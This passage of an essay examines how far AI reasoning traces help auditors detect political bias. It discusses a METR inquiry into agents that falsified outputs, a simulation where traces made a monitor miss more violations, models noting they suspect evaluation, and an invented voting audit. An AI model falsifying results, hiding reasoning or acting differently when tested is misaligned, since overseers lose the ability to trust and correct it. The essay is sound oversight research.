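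Like Greenblatt, an expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought the investigation depended heavily on the traces, and called reading them one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. That may be slightly too strong, because the investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, including discussions of many of their plans. Nobody repeated the inquiry without the traces to measure how much they helped, so we have only the judgment of the people who did the work, though they are well placed to make it.

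This inquiry also differs from an audit of votes because METR had no access to the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't change a fact and see whether that model would have acted differently. An auditor can put the speed-limit motion to a model hundreds of times. The inquiry is more like an audit of an output that nobody can reproduce, such as advice a citizen received in a long conversation with a model the developer has since retired.

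The access came with conditions too. OpenAI set the period under investigation, agreed with the investigators on seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed them to publish only 30 raw excerpts from the traces, while their private report contained more than 100. METR says the report notes any other redaction important to its conclusions, but readers can check only a small part of the evidence. In an audit of votes, publishing counts would often be enough. Reporting that the model counted the sponsor against the motion in 22 of 200 traces would inform the public while giving little help to someone trying to copy the model.

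### What a silent trace is worth

Critics can object that reasoning traces are often unfaithful too, so a trace with no mention of the sponsor is weak evidence that the sponsor didn't affect the vote.

That is right, but a trace that does give the sponsor as a reason is much more informative. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the sponsor's name swayed a particular vote. If it did, the trace gives the sponsor as a reason 40% of the time; if it didn't, only 5% of the time. These numbers are invented. After reading the trace, she should revise her estimate to one of these:

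Sponsor given as a reason: (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 77%

Sponsor not given as a reason: (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 21%

A mention in the trace raises the estimated probability of bias from 30% to 77%, while the lack of one lowers it only to 21%. With numbers like these, the trace would be a fairly good way to find bias but a poor way to rule it out.

If auditors could measure how complete a trace is, a reason's absence from it would be stronger evidence that the model didn't use that reason. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose two measures in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. They used a language model to rate both, and several frontier models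 did well on difficult tests.

Coverage is a sensible measure for hard problems, where nobody could reach the answer without the missing steps, but it shows much less about a vote. A clear paragraph about casualty figures contains everything a person needs to reach a yes vote, so a rationalization could score perfectly on both measures even if the model had based its vote on the sponsor's name. Emmons and colleagues offer the measures as a way for developers to track the effects of their design decisions, and say that developers still need separate tests for models that deliberately evade monitoring.

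How much an auditor can infer from an omission also depends on how much the model can work out without writing it down. Given Astra's lower monitorability, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses the need for auditing methods beyond reading the trace. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a proposal that companies disclose how far their models' architecture allows unwritten reasoning, and offers a rough measure of how much step-by-step work a model could do that way. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to report on such changes. Measures of unwritten reasoning would help an auditor decide how much to infer from an omission, though they wouldn't reveal what a model left out of a particular trace.

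Reasoning traces seem to have no good substitute for now. According to Infobae, Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring traces is a central part of the company's strategy against misaligned models and that the company has nothing to replace the traces.

### Traces that mislead the reader

Reading the trace can even make an auditor's judgment worse. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace, according to Exame, which cites OpenAI's system card.

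The system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop. The number matters for how seriously to take the result. If there were 30 records in each condition, the 95% margin of error for the 32-point difference would be about 23 points, and with 300 it would be about 7. Even 30 would therefore make chance an unlikely explanation, but 10 would not, because the margin would then be about 39 points. (This treats the two conditions as separate samples.)

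The reasoning may have persuaded the monitor, the extra text may have distracted it from the actions, or the two related models may have shared blind spots. Each cause would call for a different remedy. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that the problem isn't confined to this simulation.

This result is a strong reason not to give an auditor everything at once, but it doesn't justify withholding the trace altogether. The monitor could review the actions, record its verdict, and only then read the trace. If a flag from either reading counts, the combined procedure can't miss more violations than reading the actions alone, which missed 19% here. It might miss fewer, because the trace could expose some violations that the actions didn't. But it would also raise more false alarms, because an innocent record could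 be flagged at either reading.

An auditor of votes should swap the sponsoring parties and record the result before she reads any traces. If the swap changes 18 votes in 100, she should not conclude that the party's name was irrelevant, even if the traces contain careful reasoning about casualty figures. The traces may still help her explain the effect or find others.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects on practical grounds that spotting trouble in a single record is very different from raising an alarm across millions of them. The inquiry partly supports him. Its transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyze them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run some of the agents in the experiment. The investigators estimate that the analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Greenblatt wrote that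 the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators learned about the falsified outputs only on their third visit, when they had much fuller data.

An audit of one motion is far smaller. If a trace averages 1,700 tokens, as the shortest ones did in the human-rights study, 400 traces come to 680,000 tokens, or roughly 510,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person could read them all in 34 hours, about a working week, without depending on a language model to decide which passages matter. Küsters's objection applies fully to a developer who wants to monitor every political conversation its model has.

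In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose splitting a trace into segments and sending them to different auditors, who may be people, language models or ordinary programs. The auditors vote on their own segments and none sees the whole trace, which might also ease fears of copying. This would work well for finding every mention of the sponsor, but badly for finding out whether the concerns about buses stop after the sponsor is first mentioned, because the concerns and the mention might be in segments sent to different auditors. Huang and colleagues also ran part of their evaluation on problems with a known correct label for each step, which a contested motion doesn't have.

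### When the answers are enough

Auditors often don't need traces to detect political bias, because researchers already have good tests that need only answers. Answers are enough when the auditor suspects that a particular fact affects votes, can change it without changing much else, can run the same version of the model many times, and only wants to know how far the fact moves votes on average. The 30 km/h motion meets these conditions. If 200 runs under each party show a clear gap, the auditor has found the influence, and reading the traces would hardly make the finding more certain.

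The conditions fail when nobody suspects the right fact. Perhaps the model is less willing to support the limit in a town it associates with car factories. An auditor who has only ever varied sponsors, deaths and delays won't discover this, and the justifications may never mention it. The traces might, even if the model writes about it very rarely. If 2% of traces mention the factories, the chance that at least one of 200 does is

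1 − 0.98^200 = 98%

A rate of 2% would be useless to a citizen who reads the trace of a single vote, but one mention is enough to give an auditor an idea to test. If the trace mentions the town, for example, she can move the motion to a different town and see whether the votes change. This seems the best use of traces in an audit of votes because the test will show whether the idea was right, so the traces don't have to be complete or even usually faithful.

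Answers can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. According to Exame, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analyzed from real use of its coding tool Codex. These counts miss any suspicion a model didn't write down, and a model that wrote one down may not have acted on it. Still, an auditor who saw only the answers and found no gap between the parties would probably report that the model was fair. If she could also read the traces, and half of them contained a remark such as "this looks like a test for political bias", she would have good reason to rewrite her prompts and try again.

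Finally, an auditor can learn little about any one vote from an average. If the sponsor's name changes 18 votes in 100, most of the yes votes under party A would also have been yes under party B. A citizen who wants to know about the vote she received has to rely on what the model wrote at the time, if the developer kept it and will show it to her.

### Auditing the 30 km/h voter

In this invented audit, the auditor puts the motion to the model 200 times in each of four versions. The justifications always cite road deaths and never the sponsor. These are the shares of yes votes:

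| | The limit saves lives | The limit saves no lives |
|---|---|---|
| Party A sponsors it | 70% | 40% |
| Party B sponsors it | 52% | 22% |

The sponsor makes a difference of 18 points in both columns, and road deaths make a difference of 30 points in both rows, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. What she can conclude beyond this depends on her access:

| What she has | The sponsor's influence | Whether road deaths mattered | When the vote was settled |
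|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The name changes the vote by 18 points | They change the vote by 30 points | Unknown |
| Answers and token counts | Also whether the name changes the amount of hidden reasoning | Nothing new | Without any written reasoning, if the count is zero and the vote comes first in the answer; otherwise unknown |
| Reasoning summaries | Also some of the runs in which the model wrote about the party | Whether the model discussed deaths, if the summary kept it | Usually unknown |
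| Full traces | Also how the name changes what the model writes | Whether the model discussed deaths before or after it stated a verdict | Probably by the time the model states a verdict that it then keeps |
| Traces with weights | Also whether the name changes the vote that a probe predicts before the trace | Whether removing a passage about deaths changes the vote | Roughly where in the trace, and whether a probe could predict it earlier |

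The answers alone show that road deaths matter under either sponsor, so the stated reason is not generally a pretext. They also show that the justifications are incomplete, because they omit the sponsor's party. The auditor could publish these findings without any cooperation from the developer.

Full traces help the auditor explain the gap between the parties. Suppose she reads the 200 traces in which party B sponsors a limit that saves lives, and finds 22 where the model counts party B's sponsorship against the motion, for example by suggesting that the party has an ulterior motive. Only 4 of those 22 end in a yes (18%), compared with 100 of the other 178 (56%). If the 22 had ended in a yes as often as the others, about 12 would have done so. The remarks about party B would then account for about 8 lost yes votes in 200, or about 4 points of the 18-point gap.

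For the remaining 14 points, the traces contain no open remark about the party, but the auditor can still look for indirect effects. Because she chose the sponsor herself and changed nothing else, any difference between the two sets of traces that is too large for chance must come from the name. Suppose 150 of the 200 traces for party A begin with casualty figures, but only 90 of those for party B do, and the rest begin with delays. The name then affects which evidence the model considers first. The justifications would not have revealed this, because they all cite road deaths.

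Even the estimate of 4 points is uncertain, partly because it rests on only 22 traces. The model might also have voted no in those runs without the remark about party B, and added it as one more argument. To find out, the auditor would have to delete the remark and let the model continue from the edited trace, which requires the weights or a developer willing to run the edited traces. If about 12 of the 22 runs then end in a yes, the remark probably mattered. If only about 4 do, as before, the decision probably had other causes.

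With access to the model's weights, she can also cut off each trace after every sentence and have the model vote immediately. Suppose the vote usually settles a fifth of the way through the trace, before the model has written anything about casualties. The later passage about casualties then had little effect on the vote. Road deaths still mattered, because the answers have already shown that they change the vote by 30 points. The motion mentioned them, so they could have influenced the model's activations before it wrote a word.

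Even this access may not settle the cases in which the sponsor or road deaths alone would have been enough for a yes.

### A trace rebuilt from the answer

An auditor who can't get the real trace might ask another model to reconstruct it. *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for closed models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which in one probe used 9,949 tokens but returned only its final answer. The system gives the question and the answer to a second model, the decoder, which writes a first-person account of how someone might have arrived at that answer. A third model then cleans up the text.

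Wang and colleagues produce reconstructions as training material for other models, and a reconstruction may be useful for that whether or not it matches the original. They describe it as a proxy and don't claim to recover the hidden reasoning. The word "auditable" in their full title refers to the form of the text, which has to be organized in stages and self-contained. They report a controlled check on one mathematics problem.

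For someone auditing a vote, the difficulty lies in what the decoder receives. If q is the question, y the visible answer, z the hidden trace and c the reconstruction, then

p(c | q, y, z) = p(c | q, y)

The decoder receives only the question and answer, so the hidden trace can affect its reconstruction only through the answer. For example, a model might answer the same question in two runs with the same yes and the same sentence about road deaths. In one run, its hidden trace weighs casualty figures. In the other, it decides that party A can be trusted on road safety and considers nothing else. The decoder's reconstructions can't help an auditor tell the two runs apart.

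The decoder's instructions make the text even less useful to an auditor. The decoder has the answer from the start, but its prompt instructs it not to announce the answer partway through, so the text reads as though someone were still working the problem out. If the text is too short, the system prompts the decoder to add more, including alternatives and checks it left out. An auditor looking for considerations that the voting model raised and dropped could instead be reading about alternatives that the decoder made up to reach the required length.

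Comparing reconstructions across sponsors wouldn't help either. The decoder is a DeepSeek model by default, and it may have its own tendencies when it reads a party's name. If the reconstructions for party B's motion contained disparaging remarks about the party, those remarks would come from DeepSeek, and an auditor would be wrong to attribute them to Claude.
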